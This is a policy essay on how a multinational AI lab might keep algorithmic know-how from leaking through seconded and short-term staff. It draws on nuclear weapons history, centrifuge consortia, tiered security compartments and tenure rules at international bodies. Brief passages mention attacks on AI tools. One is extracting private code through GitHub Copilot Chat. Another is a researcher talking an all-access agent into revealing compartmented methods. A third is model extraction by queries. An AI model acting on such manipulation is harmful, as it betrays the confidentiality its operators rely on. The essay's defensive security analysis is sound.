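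They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, mostly American. By the late 1980s these people designed weapons with computer programs of up to a million lines, but they did not think that anybody with the program could do the job. The programs left out important physics, and a prediction within 25% of the measured yield counted as pretty good. Designers learned from experience which results to trust. A newcomer with a suitable physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers. One designer had tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic."

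Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory, opened in California in 1952. Its cleared staff could see all the diagrams and data from Los Alamos, but very few of them had ever designed a weapon, and poor relations between the two laboratories made working together awkward. Livermore's first two bombs, tested in the spring of 1953, barely went off, and one left the tower that held it standing. The laboratory had no successful test until March 1955.

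Livermore's failures are limited as evidence because the lab deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos. It was trying out a new core material, so the failures may show only that new designs often fail. Overseas programmes started more cautiously, and all their first tests worked, as far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish. They admit that this counts against a strong version of their view.

There are other reasons for caution. Weapons designers in the early 1990s were fighting a proposed ban on nuclear tests, so it suited them to say that no document or computer could replace their judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi reasonably reply that the minority of staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who had some reason to. They have less to say about their interviewees having mostly worked on compact modern weapons, which leave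 little room for error compared with simpler bombs. Nearly every country also had to produce its own fissile material while designing its bomb, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken.

Their study argues convincingly that drawings alone are not enough to copy a design quickly. Its case that a country needs people who have done the work before is much weaker, because every country that lacked such people and persisted seems to have succeeded anyway. Dennis similarly concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower, costlier and more prone to early failures, but is unlikely to stop it. The delay can still be useful. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament harder to reverse.

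### What three beginners worked out from published sources

In the spring of 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory tried to find out how far a country could get towards a nuclear bomb without secret information or anyone who had made one before. It asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb using only unclassified material. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that gets government records declassified, has published the redacted files on this "Nth Country Experiment".

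The three could read anything public and use the laboratory's computers for their calculations. They had to avoid classified information and communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing. James Frank, a veteran Livermore designer, explained that the writing rule was meant to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

They picked the harder of the two wartime designs, partly because it was a more interesting problem. The laboratory had expected the project to last a year, but it took nearly three, and their combined work came to about three years of full-time effort. They finished with a design detailed enough for a machine shop to make, though nobody built it. Dobson later recalled Frank telling them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

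MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees had said that a newcomer needed five years of working beside experienced people to become useful. These three took less time than that and had no such help. But they knew that a bomb was possible, and they had twenty years of published work on explosives and reactors to draw on. They were also in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and Frank did not think just any three physicists could have managed it. The Nuclear Museum reports that some experts doubt the result, including two who wrote a critique for the original report. So much of the critique is still secret that it is hard to know how serious their objections were.

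But they only had to produce a design on paper. They never had to cast explosives or melt plutonium, which is where the British lost so much time. Their imaginary country would also have needed plutonium plants costing about $60 million, several hundred people to run them, explosives factories and a test bunker. Frank told his audiences that understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints. The experiment undermines the idea that a country needs veterans to *design* a simple bomb, but doesn't show how much they would help in making one.

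This is awkward for an AI lab because design and manufacture are much closer together in software. Once a team has written its training code correctly, a computer does the rest, with no metal castings that can shrink as they set. Very large training runs are an exception, since keeping all the processors working together is a kind of manufacturing. For methods a team can try on a modest machine, the three physicists may be a better guide than Penney's team.

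The rule about eyebrows applies equally to the planning meetings that a returned secondee attends, because a contract can do little to control her facial expressions.

### What carries over to AI

Nuclear and AI programmes differ mainly in what they need besides know-how. In the 1940s and 1950s, returning scientists could do little until somebody had produced fissile material, which required a huge industrial effort. Construction of the Hanford reactors, which made the American plutonium, employed 45,000 people at its peak. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws lessons for AI from the history of atomic spying, observes that advanced AI does not obviously require any such effort to purify rare materials. It does require chips, but a government can buy them or rent them by the hour.

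This difference is smaller at the frontier, because few countries have enough chips for the largest training runs. According to the essay, if governments restrict the chip trade further, solving problems in the physical world could again separate the leader from the rest. A returning secondee would then be in roughly the position of a British bomb designer in 1947, who had a good idea of what to build but not enough material to build it. She could still run small experiments, though, whereas Penney's team had no plutonium to experiment with.

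Controls on materials can also fail because of what people know. After the war the Western allies tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore. The ore left to the Soviet Union was poor, and extracting enough bomb-grade uranium from it would have been slow and expensive. But the ore was good enough for making plutonium, and spies had supplied the design of a plutonium bomb. Forethought's proposed limit on training runs could fail in a similar way, because a secondee who has learned to get more out of each arithmetic operation would help her home programme build a better model without breaking the rule.

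Nuclear know-how also stayed useful for longer than AI know-how does. The 1945 design that British scientists knew when they left Los Alamos was still a sensible starting point seven years later. At the rate of progress that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, AI methods five years out of date would need about 180 times as much computing as current ones. A manual that a secondee wrote from memory would be obsolete long before her institute had followed it for five years, though her judgement would probably stay useful for longer. But because AI methods date so quickly, the institute could gain a good deal from getting fresh knowledge even a few months early.

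Missing skills should also be much quicker to rebuild in AI. Nuclear tests were rare, expensive and hard to learn from, because the explosion destroyed any instrument close enough to record what was happening. Designers needed years to develop their judgement partly because they had so few chances to learn from mistakes. An AI researcher with a rented cluster can try an idea on a small model and, if it fails, try again the same week. Where small experiments are informative, the five or nine years in the table could easily shrink to months.

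Equipment can also replace skill. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. This happens quickly in AI, because once somebody has turned a fiddly method into a few lines of reliable code, anyone who gets the code can use it. But buying equipment is not always enough. Iraq spent some fifteen years and a great deal of money on a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War, and bought furnaces, cameras and computers, but had still not built a weapon. Israel's bombing of its reactor in 1981 was one reason, but inspectors found that the programme's main weakness was a shortage of skilled people.

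The ability to choose what to work on is probably the skill least likely to be built into a machine. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* calls this research taste and argues that spies could not easily steal it. It cites one researcher's impression that professors at Berkeley have better taste than advanced doctoral students, who have much better taste than beginners. It is unclear whether the best researchers in the world differ as much from their closest rivals. If they do, a secondment is an unusually good way to acquire taste, because it puts a promising researcher beside a better one for two years.

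Finally, a bomb programme could succeed without overtaking anyone. Britain wanted a weapon that worked, and a bomb as good as the American one of 1945 was still devastating in 1952. A home programme that took five years to reproduce an old AI model would have little to show for it, since by then people could probably download something better. Britain, too, had only caught up with where its rival used to be. Some of the British had hoped that their test would impress the Americans enough to work with them again, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb a month later.

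## Can the lab limit what each researcher learns?

The British scientists could write a bomb manual from memory because, between them, they had worked in most of the divisions at Los Alamos. A multinational lab could make it harder for staff to reconstruct its work by dividing that work into compartments, each open only to named people whose jobs require it. This would limit how much of the lab's work a secondee sees, but not how good she becomes at her own part. To limit her skill as well, the lab would have to hide its methods from her. It could put them in a system that she can use but not inspect, or leave more of the work to AI.

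### One question at five levels of security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security for algorithmic insights, one for each class of adversary. They illustrate the levels with an invented company whose training team has found a recipe that needs far less computing power than competitors use. Dr Chen, who works on training data, wants to know how well the recipe works with different kinds of data so her team can decide what to prioritise next.

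If the company has no compartments and little other security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr Chen downloads it to her laptop. At level 1, the company encrypts and logs its messages but still has no compartments, so any employee who can log in can open the training team's files.

Under Level 2's informal need-to-know rule, Dr Chen can no longer open the files. She asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how the recipe's efficiency varies with the data. This works only if managers are disciplined about what they share.

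Level 3, which is meant to stop organised criminals and disloyal employees, makes the compartments formal. Each has a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. The recipe is in ALPINE and Dr Chen works in SUMMIT, so someone cleared for ALPINE writes her a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings. The company's software logs the transfer and raises an alert, because nobody has sent anything from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. An employee who kept asking for summaries from one compartment after another would soon stand out.

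At level 4, which should withstand routine operations by leading intelligence agencies, each compartment has its own encryption keys. An intruder who controlled every server in SUMMIT still couldn't read ALPINE's files. Two people must approve Dr Chen's summary, and her copy carries a marker that would identify her if the copy leaked. The operating system tracks any document she makes from the summary and restricts where she can send it.

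Level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. The compartments are in separate, shielded facilities, and nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive ones. Dr Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE. Her question goes through administrators who are not cleared to see technical material. Two ALPINE researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and two people oversee its handover on a storage device.

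### What Dr Chen doesn't get to see

The example covers what an attacker would gain at each level, but not whether Dr Chen's team still makes good decisions about data. From level 2 upwards, someone who doesn't do her job has to guess what information she needs. Collins's laser-builders had this problem even with generous hosts. For example, an ALPINE researcher might leave out an odd result on short documents that Dr Chen would have recognised at once as a sign of a fault in her data.

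Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it particularly difficult to confine each AI researcher to one compartment, because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. They advise organising the work so that few people need to do this. But the best data depends on the training method, the best training method depends on the design of the model, and the design depends on the chips. Wherever a lab draws the boundaries between these areas, some researchers will need knowledge from both sides.

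Other drawbacks become noticeable at level 3. At level 5, nobody may work on insights remotely, travel is restricted, and staff might have to live on site. The special buildings and the vetting could take years to set up. The RAND panel agreed on nearly all the facts but disagreed sharply about whether measures like these were worth the expense. Experts who wanted strict security generally accepted that it would be expensive, and those who stressed the expense generally accepted that the security was necessary.

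A lab also has to hire people who can work elsewhere. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the policy researcher Dean Ball predicts that top engineers who are told to live in rural North Dakota will join a startup instead. Sella Nevo, who worked on both of RAND's security studies, replies in the same article that the top security level would affect only small groups, because most of a lab's work doesn't require reading a frontier model's weights.

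Nevo was talking about RAND's earlier levels for weights, and his answer is less reassuring for insights. A lab can keep its weights on a few servers that most staff never touch, but insights come up in code reviews, planning meetings and lunch conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, including Nevo, therefore expect security to conflict more with productivity for insights than for weights. A multinational lab would probably have to settle for level 3 in most of its work and keep the stricter rules for a handful of insights.

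### Whose clearance counts?

A multinational lab could hardly follow one of the Level 5 rules. Only people within a single national clearance regime, such as cleared US persons, may see the most sensitive insights, and the lab may not routinely share them with foreign governments or foreign staff. In a lab with seven member states, most employees would be foreigners to any one of them. If the lab adopted one country's clearance system, the other six governments would be paying for research that their own citizens couldn't see. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also allow for an "equivalent verification process", which could include a system that several states run together.

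Uranium enrichment offers a model. The UK Government's *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007) is the published text of a treaty that Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands signed in Cardiff in 2005. The treaty covers the company that designs and makes Urenco's centrifuges. A national agency in each country clears people for access, using minimum standards agreed by all four countries. The treaty also matches up their secrecy grades, so that Dutch *geheim* corresponds to French *secret défense*. To see anything graded confidential or higher, a person needs both a clearance and a reason to know. Citizens of any other country also need the unanimous agreement of a joint committee. If classified information leaks, the agency concerned must promptly tell the other three, investigate, and report what it has done to prevent a repeat.

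An AI lab could copy most of this, but the rule about other countries' citizens would cause trouble because frontier labs recruit from all over the world. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. If a European lab wanted to hire some of them, each case would go to a committee where any member could veto it.

More fundamentally, a national agency is a poor judge of the risk that a secondee poses to the lab. The Dutch agency can find out whether a Dutch researcher has gambling debts or might sell secrets to Russia. But it has no particular reason to worry that she will share too much of what she learns with the Dutch AI programme. A purely national lab can avoid this problem, because the same government clears its staff and wants its secrets kept.

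Shared clearance could therefore help to keep outsiders out, but the lab would need another rule to limit what each member state learns. It could cap the number of compartments in which a state has secondees. With seven member states, eight compartments and a cap of three, each compartment could still have secondees from two or three countries, while no state would see even half of the lab's work. The cap would have to include compartments where a state's former secondees worked. Otherwise a state could cover three compartments now, three more in two years' time and the last two after that.

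Two governments could get around the cap by pooling what their researchers had learned. The lab would also need some people with access to all eight compartments, to combine the work into one model. Borrowing those people from a member state would be unwise.

### Narrower but no less skilled

Compartments do not limit how skilled a researcher becomes in her own area. If the lab had applied the level 5 rules to the secondee who spent eighteen months in the reinforcement learning team, she would have gone home knowing very little about the lab's data mixture or how it keeps thousands of processors working together. But she would still have taken home her own judgement and knowledge of her team's settings and failed experiments. She might have become slightly better at reinforcement learning than under looser rules, because she would have worked on nothing else.

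Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that compartments are meant to limit the damage from any one breach and reduce the number of people who know everything. This is a sensible defence against a rival who wants to copy the whole lab, but a home programme may need much less. If a researcher's home institute has a good data team and plenty of processors but nobody who understands reinforcement learning, the knowledge in that one compartment is all it lacks.

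The lab could assign secondees to areas where their home programmes are already strong, so that they would have more to contribute and less to take home. Governments would probably ask for the opposite, since a state that lends a good researcher for two years will want her to learn something new to its own programme.

### Could secondees use a system they can't see inside?

Urenco's partners dealt with a similar problem by separating the people who run centrifuges from the people who know how to make them. The know-how belongs to the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which designs and manufactures the machines. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) describes the enrichment plants as, in principle, "black boxes". Their operators feed in uranium and take out enriched uranium, but have no access to the technology inside.

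France joined this arrangement when the state-controlled company Areva bought half of ETC from Urenco. According to the European Commission's decision approving the deal, *Areva/Urenco/ETC JV* (2004), Urenco had moved its factories, intellectual property and the necessary employees into ETC. ETC would keep to research, design and manufacturing, while Urenco and Areva would go on competing to sell enriched uranium. Owning half of ETC didn't entitle Areva to ETC's secrets, because the Cardiff treaty requires the governments to make sure that shareholders get no classified information through their shareholding.

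France had good reasons to accept machines that it couldn't look inside. Its existing plant forced uranium gas through porous membranes, which took about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per unit of enrichment work. A modern centrifuge plant needed about 50. The French atomic energy commission had put aside its own centrifuge development, and Areva considered the deal "by far the most economic, the least risky and the quickest solution".

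Hibbs and Rengifo mention two exceptions to the seal: nuclear regulators, who need some design information to be sure that a plant is safe, and the people who build the centrifuges for the plants. A multinational AI lab would need similar exceptions. Member governments would want their own experts to check that a model was safe before relying on it, and somebody would have to build and repair the training system. Khan got access to Urenco's designs through a contractor, though that was decades before ETC took over the technology.

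Even so, the arrangement seems to have kept the know-how fairly concentrated. Britain has been one of Urenco's three partner countries for more than fifty years and has an enrichment plant on its soil. Yet the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) reports that Britain asked the company for help when it wanted to make submarine fuel again. The panel thinks the most practical option would be a separate military plant with ETC's centrifuges. This is only weak evidence that Britain couldn't make its own centrifuges, since buying from an experienced supplier may be cheaper.

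The same case shows that a sealed machine doesn't limit what its owner does with it. The panel finds that the treaties give the other partners no legal power to prevent such a plant, although these partners could use their votes in ETC to block the supply of centrifuges. The founders of an AI lab would need to decide in advance whether a member could use the sealed training system for, say, a military model.

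For a secondee, the AI version would be an interface to a training system that somebody else maintains. Suppose she has a new way to score a model's legal advice. She uploads the practice questions and her scoring program, chooses the size of the model, and starts the run. The next day she gets a graph of the model's scores and some sample answers. She never sees the training code, the number of attempts the model made at each question, or whatever kept the run stable overnight. Some AI companies already sell a simpler service like this, in which a customer uploads examples and rents a model trained on them without receiving the weights.

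She could still learn a good deal by experimenting. If she trains on a thousand questions, then two thousand, then four thousand, she can see where extra questions stop helping. Knowing that number might save her institute weeks of computing time, and she would have found it without opening a confidential file. AI Frontiers reports that outside researchers extracted chunks of one OpenAI model in a similar way, just by sending it queries. The lab could limit her to a few experiments a week or give her only rounded scores, but either would make her worse at her job.

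A centrifuge operator can run a plant well without knowing how the rotors were made, because the machine should do the same thing every day. But researchers at a frontier lab spend much of their time changing the training system. When an experiment fails, a researcher needs to know whether the idea was bad or something in the system broke, and she can't tell from a graph. If she had no access to the system, someone who did would have to investigate for her, and that person would get the practice she had come for.

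A sealed system would suit some secondees much better than others. Those who test models for dangerous abilities, collect data in their own language or adapt a finished model for hospitals could do most of their work through the interface, so the lab would lose little by keeping its training code from them. But a secondee who came to improve the training methods could do little through the interface, and her government might ask why it was lending her.

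### What if AI agents hold the know-how?

A lab might instead let its secondees see everything but do less of the work themselves. AI agents, which carry out long tasks using tools such as code editors, could write the training software, start the runs and deal with failures. The lab would store what it learned in the agents' instructions, the records they consult and their weights. If the training loss spiked, an agent would compare the spike with hundreds of earlier ones and decide whether to restart the run. The secondee on duty would see what the agent did but might never learn to make that decision herself.

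Know-how of this kind is a set of files, which a lab can encrypt and guard like model weights. It doesn't leave when a researcher's contract ends. But a thief who copied the files would get all of it at once, so the lab would be exchanging a slow leak through many people for a small chance of losing everything.

AI companies have moved some way in this direction. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

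The code figure is a poor measure of who holds the know-how. An engineer who tells Claude what to write and corrects the result may understand the method as well as if she had typed the code herself. The 26% figure is more relevant, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and it has a commercial interest in a high number. Even if the figure is right, people were still leading about three-quarters of the work.

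An independent test found a similar division between engineering and judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models may do better.

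In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. For now, a lab could probably move much of its routine engineering into files, but its researchers would keep developing the judgement that makes them valuable at home.

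Agents would also make it harder to keep compartments separate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to all of a lab's code may reveal one team's methods to another through its suggestions. In 2025 researchers showed that an attacker could use GitHub's Copilot Chat to extract source code from private repositories. The obvious precaution is to give each compartment its own agent, with no access to information from the others.

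But an agent with access to every compartment might solve Dr Chen's problem. It could read the full recipe, compare it with her data and recommend what to prioritise, without showing anyone in SUMMIT how ALPINE works. In principle, it could combine insights that the lab doesn't let any one person combine. The lab would have to be very sure that a curious researcher couldn't talk the agent into explaining its recommendations.

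### What a home programme could do with one sentence

AI agents would also help the people receiving the know-how. Suppose our secondee tells her colleagues at the institute only that the lab scores legal advice by having a second model argue against it. A few years ago, they would have needed months to turn that sentence into a working method. Now the institute's agents could write a dozen versions in an afternoon, test them on a small model overnight and identify the promising ones by morning.

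Agents might make up for the hands-on experience that Collins's go-betweens lacked. They could learn by trial and error, because a failed software experiment costs much less than a failed laser. If the secondee would need most of a year to rebuild by hand the tools she had left behind, good agents might also cut that to a month or two.

The evidence for this is indirect, but Kirgis and colleagues reported that their agents could do the engineering once somebody had given them the question. Agents can't make up for a shortage of processors, though, and a secondee's institute would also need capable agents, when the lab might keep its best ones to itself. However, member states are likely to get access to the lab's models in return for their money, so the institute could use the lab's own model to reconstruct the lab's methods.

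Locked files and compartments would leave a researcher who returns home with less code to remember and fewer projects to talk about. But if agents can write the code and still struggle to tell a good result from a bad one, her institute needs her judgement more than her code. A home programme with good agents could get more out of her than one without them, because it could test her suggestions almost as fast as she made them.

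## How long should staff stay, and who should employ them?

A multinational lab that wants to keep its know-how should employ most of its core researchers itself and give them good reasons to stay for a decade. Secondees would leave much sooner and return to jobs at their home programmes. But member states have reasons to prefer short stays, and several international bodies limit most of their staff to seven years.

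### How many people would leave each year?

If a lab has N researchers who stay for T years on average, N/T of them leave each year. A lab of 1,000 on three-year terms would lose about 333 people a year and have about 3,300 former researchers after ten years. On ten-year terms, it would lose 100 a year, or 1,000 in a decade.

The formula assumes that the lab stays the same size and that people leave at a steady rate. A new lab that hired everyone in its first year on ten-year contracts would lose nobody for ten years and then everybody at once. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that states destroy these weapons, seems to have faced a milder version of this problem. Its member states adopted a seven-year limit for most staff in 1999. A later decision by the OPCW (2003) set average turnover at one-seventh a year, which is what the formula gives when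 T is seven. It also let the director-general keep some people past the limit to keep the organisation working, but only until the end of 2009.

Longer terms don't reduce the total experience a lab loses. With three-year terms, 333 people leave each year with three years' experience each, and with ten-year terms, 100 people leave each year with ten years' experience each. Both come to about 1,000 person-years.

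A home programme would still gain less from the ten-year leavers, because much of what they know is old. If only the last eighteen months of anyone's methods and results are still worth copying, the three-year leavers take home 500 person-years of fresh knowledge a year, and the ten-year leavers 150. This overstates the benefit of long terms, since judgement lasts longer than methods and someone with ten years of it would be a valuable recruit.

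Even with long terms, staff would keep returning to every member state. If seven states provided equal numbers of staff, each would get back about 48 people a year with three-year terms and about 14 with ten-year terms. Between them, those 14 could still know something about every compartment in the lab, unless the lab limited how many compartments one state's researchers could enter.

How long people stay depends partly on who employs them. The lab could borrow secondees, hire its own staff for a fixed term, or offer permanent posts:

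| | Secondees | Fixed-term staff | Permanent staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays the salary? | The home employer | The lab | The lab |
| Where is the next job? | At the home programme | Anywhere, often at home | At the lab |
| Typical stay | 2–4 years | 3–7 years | Perhaps 15 years |
| Leavers a year from 1,000 researchers | 250–500 | 143–333 | About 67 |

The figure of 15 years is a guess, and would be optimistic if private companies kept offering the lab's researchers a lot more money.

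### Secondees on their government's payroll

The European Union has detailed rules for borrowing staff from its member states. Under the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12.11.2008 laying down rules on the secondment* (2008), a national expert must have worked for her employer for at least a year before joining the Commission. The employer keeps paying her salary and remains responsible for her pension, while the Commission usually adds an allowance. The first secondment lasts between six months and two years, and the Commission can extend it to four years, or to six in exceptional cases. The Commission's *Vacancy Notice for a Post of Seconded National Expert* (2026), for a 24-month post in digital policy, shows that the same rules still apply.

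During the loan, the expert must act only in the interests of the EU and take no instructions from her government. That is hard for someone whose government pays her and will probably decide her next promotion. And at an AI lab, her government would not need to instruct her, since she would learn what it wanted to know by doing her job.

Two of the Commission's precautions would suit an AI lab. Seconded experts may not do middle or senior management jobs, even while standing in for their boss. At a lab, this rule would keep secondees out of many posts that involve seeing work from several compartments. Experts must also normally come from a public body, a university or a non-profit research organisation, so that private interests don't compromise the Commission's independence. A lab with this rule could turn down researchers on loan from a company that sells models. Their government might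 object, especially if that company was its home programme.

The rules on ending a loan would be much riskier. Either the Commission or the employer can end one with three months' notice, and the employer needs no notice if its essential interests are at stake. The expert can leave early only if both of them agree. Under these rules, a government planning a breakout (leaving the lab or breaking the agreement to build frontier AI alone) could wait until an important training run had finished and call all its secondees home the next day.

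An expert who has served the maximum time at the European Commission must wait six years before it will borrow her again. The Commission's *SNE Privacy Statement* calls this a cooling-off period, but it only stops her from returning to the Commission, so she can start work at home the next day. At an AI lab, such a rule might even spread know-how further, because a government that wanted to keep its knowledge up to date would have to send a different person each time, and more of its people would have seen the lab from the inside.

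Shared laboratories have used similar terms. Under the European Fusion Development Agreement (EFDA), research institutes across Europe lent staff to JET, a fusion experiment near Oxford. Secondments normally lasted between four weeks and four years, though scientists who came for a particular set of experiments could stay for less time. Even a visit that short could let know-how leave an AI lab, since many of Collins's laser-builders learned what they needed through visits and telephone calls.

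Like secondments, many Fulbright grants that bring foreign students to American universities require them to go home afterwards. The students' visas usually require two years at home before they can settle in the United States. In *How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?* (2016), the economists Shulamit Kahn and Megan MacGarvie compared Fulbright scientists with similar foreign scientists who were free to stay. Scientists from poorer countries did markedly less research if they worked outside the United States, but location made little difference for those from rich countries.

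Kahn and MacGarvie measured what the scientists themselves published, not what colleagues learned from them. Academic science is also very different from secret engineering. Still, the result fits the earlier case of the engineer who returned to an institute with 500 processors and had little use for his best skill. Forced return probably helps most in countries that already have good laboratories, and for an AI lab these are the member states most capable of a breakout.

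### Seven years, then out

A few international bodies hire their own staff but offer most of them no career. *国際機構における職員任期政策と職員の身分保障問題*, a study in a journal of the Japanese foreign ministry, names two of them, the OPCW and the organisation preparing to enforce the ban on nuclear tests (CTBTO). The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, also normally limits its professional staff to seven years, but makes exceptions. The United Nations and many other bodies give at least some staff permanent contracts.

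The CTBTO's *Staff Regulations and Rules* (2023) allow contracts of up to three years at a time, and a recent CTBTO job advertisement gives seven years as the longest anyone can stay. If that limit covered all of the roughly 300 staff and everyone served the full seven years, about 43 would leave each year. The real number is probably higher, because some people leave early.

New staff swear to act only in the organisation's interests and to take no instructions from any government. Secondees make much the same promise, but the organisation's own staff should find it easier to keep, because the organisation pays them. Their loyalty is likely to weaken towards the end of their time there, because by the sixth year a sensible person is looking for another job, and her own government may be the obvious employer.

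One CTBTO rule would be dangerous for an AI lab. In exceptional circumstances, staff can take unpaid leave to do temporary technical work for their government at its request. If a training run in its national AI programme were failing, a government could use a rule like this to call back its best researcher for a month, after which she would return to the lab and learn more.

Both the CTBTO and the OPCW expect former staff to keep secrets. The CTBTO's rule has no end date, while individual agreements with the OPCW (2015) last for five years after staff leave. Five years would be longer than most algorithmic insights stay useful, but neither obligation covers the skills that staff take with them.

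In 2023 the OPCW's member states acknowledged that the seven-year limit might be making it harder for the organisation to do its job. The OPCW (2023) therefore allowed the director-general to keep people in up to ten posts for as much as three more years, one year at a time. The OPCW (2025) then allowed former staff to return for another seven years, in no more than 20 posts at any time. They can return only once, and should normally have been away for at least three years. The member states will review this in 2027.

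The International Renewable Energy Agency has had similar trouble. Its head warned in the *Report of the Director General Staff Tenure Policy* that limits on service made the agency "very vulnerable" to losing knowledge and competent staff. The head of any organisation would probably want to keep good people, so the OPCW decisions are better evidence because they came from the governments that had imposed the limit.

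None of the three OPCW decisions mentions what former staff might do with their knowledge in their home countries. The governments were worried about what the organisation lost, perhaps because nearly all of them have given up chemical weapons and have little to gain from an inspector's expertise. An AI lab with a seven-year limit would lose experienced people in the same way, but its member states would have strong reasons to hire them.

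### Why members would resist permanent posts

Governments keep the limits despite these problems partly because every member wants its share of the jobs. The CTBTO's 300 staff come from more than 90 countries, which is three or four people per country. A permanent employee could hold one of these posts for thirty years while other countries waited for a turn. OPCW's *Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (2010) points out that filling the vacancies the limit creates affects the mix of regions and nationalities on the staff.

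Limits on how long staff stay also bring in people with recent experience elsewhere. According to the Japanese study, people regard limits as a useful way to stop an organisation from growing too large and set in its ways, though they cause problems with continuity. This argument for limits is stronger in AI than in most fields, because someone who has spent ten years inside one lab may be very good at methods that everybody else has dropped. But the lab could bring in newer methods by hiring some new people every year, without making the others leave.

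Independence is a less convincing reason to limit how long staff stay. Governments may fear that permanent staff will come to run the lab for their own purposes, and regular turnover makes that harder. But a researcher who needs a job at home in two years has more reason to please her government than one who expects to stay at the lab until she retires. If each member wants staff who are independent of the other members, permanent posts are probably better.

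Governments would be even more reluctant to give up their researchers. A country with forty people who can manage a large training run might lend four of them for two years, but would hesitate to lose four permanently. It may also see the return of trained people as part of what it is paying for, as CERN's members do.

CERN combines short and long stays. Its fellows, most of them recent graduates, come for up to three years. Staff start on fixed-term contracts, and some later get permanent posts. This lets member states keep sending young people while a smaller group stays to keep the machines running.

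An AI lab could use a similar mix of its own employees and secondees. Suppose 700 of its 1,000 researchers are employees who stay for ten years on average, and 300 are secondees who stay for two. Each year 70 employees and 150 secondees would leave, so secondees would account for more than two-thirds of departures despite being only 30% of the staff.

The lab could therefore protect more know-how by choosing the secondees' work carefully than by persuading its employees to stay a little longer. If the employees stayed for fourteen years instead of ten, only 20 fewer people would leave each year. If the secondees tested models or adapted them for hospitals, using the sealed interface described earlier, 150 people a year would go home having seen little of the training methods. Member states would accept these limits more easily if some of their citizens were among the 700 employees. EFAI,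 the planned European lab, intends to recruit its own researchers, so it would not first have to persuade its members to give up secondments.

### Moving people between posts

Security specialists recommend rotating staff between jobs within an organisation, whereas the seven-year limits move people out of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include this rotation at level 4, along with compulsory holidays, for people with unusually powerful access. Whoever covers for an administrator on holiday may notice that he has been opening files unrelated to his work. Rotation also prevents anyone from working unsupervised in the same post for years.

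Rotating staff between teams helps the lab catch people who misuse their access, but it can also teach staff a great deal. A secondee who spent six months each on data, early training and reinforcement learning would go home with a fair idea of how the whole process fits together. Her government would otherwise have had to lend three people to learn as much.

At level 5, staff in the most sensitive compartments rarely transfer. Each transfer needs a formal review, sometimes followed by a gap before the person starts in the new compartment. But level 5 also includes everything from level 4, so the lab has to rotate some people without letting them see anything new. The simplest way is to rotate duties inside one compartment. In the RAND study's invented company, two administrators in ALPINE could swap jobs every few months without either learning what SUMMIT does.

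A compartment with only five researchers might not have anyone to swap. In that case, the lab could rely on compulsory holidays, perhaps of two or three weeks. A secondee on holiday learns nothing about other compartments, and whoever covers for her can see what she has been working on.

### Could the lab pay people to stay?

A lab could put no limit on how long people stay and try to make them reluctant to leave. It could offer high pay, but it would be competing with American companies that can offer shares as well as salaries. It could also offer a generous pension that employees lose if they leave within, say, eight years. The pension would give them a stronger reason to stay as they learned more, until the eight years were up.

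Neither would work as well on secondees, because their salaries come from home and their pensions usually build up there too. The CTBTO, for instance, lets seconded experts stay out of the United Nations pension fund if they have adequate cover in their own country. The lab could offer secondees its own contracts when their secondments end, as the European Commission can, but governments would soon stop lending their best people if the lab kept them.

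International bodies often pay to make it easier for staff to go home. The CTBTO pays for staff recruited from abroad to visit their own country every two years, and requires them to spend at least a week there. It also gives them a grant to move back when they leave. Staff who become permanent residents of another country may lose such benefits. This suits a body that wants its staff to keep their ties with home, but an AI lab might prefer them to settle near the office.

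The host country could help by offering researchers and their families permanent residence, schools and eventually citizenship. People with children at a local school are less likely to move. But while a Korean researcher who settled in France would be less likely to take her know-how to Seoul, she could easily leave the lab and take it to a French company. The other members might reasonably suspect the host of using the lab to keep their researchers, and might insist on spreading the lab over several countries.

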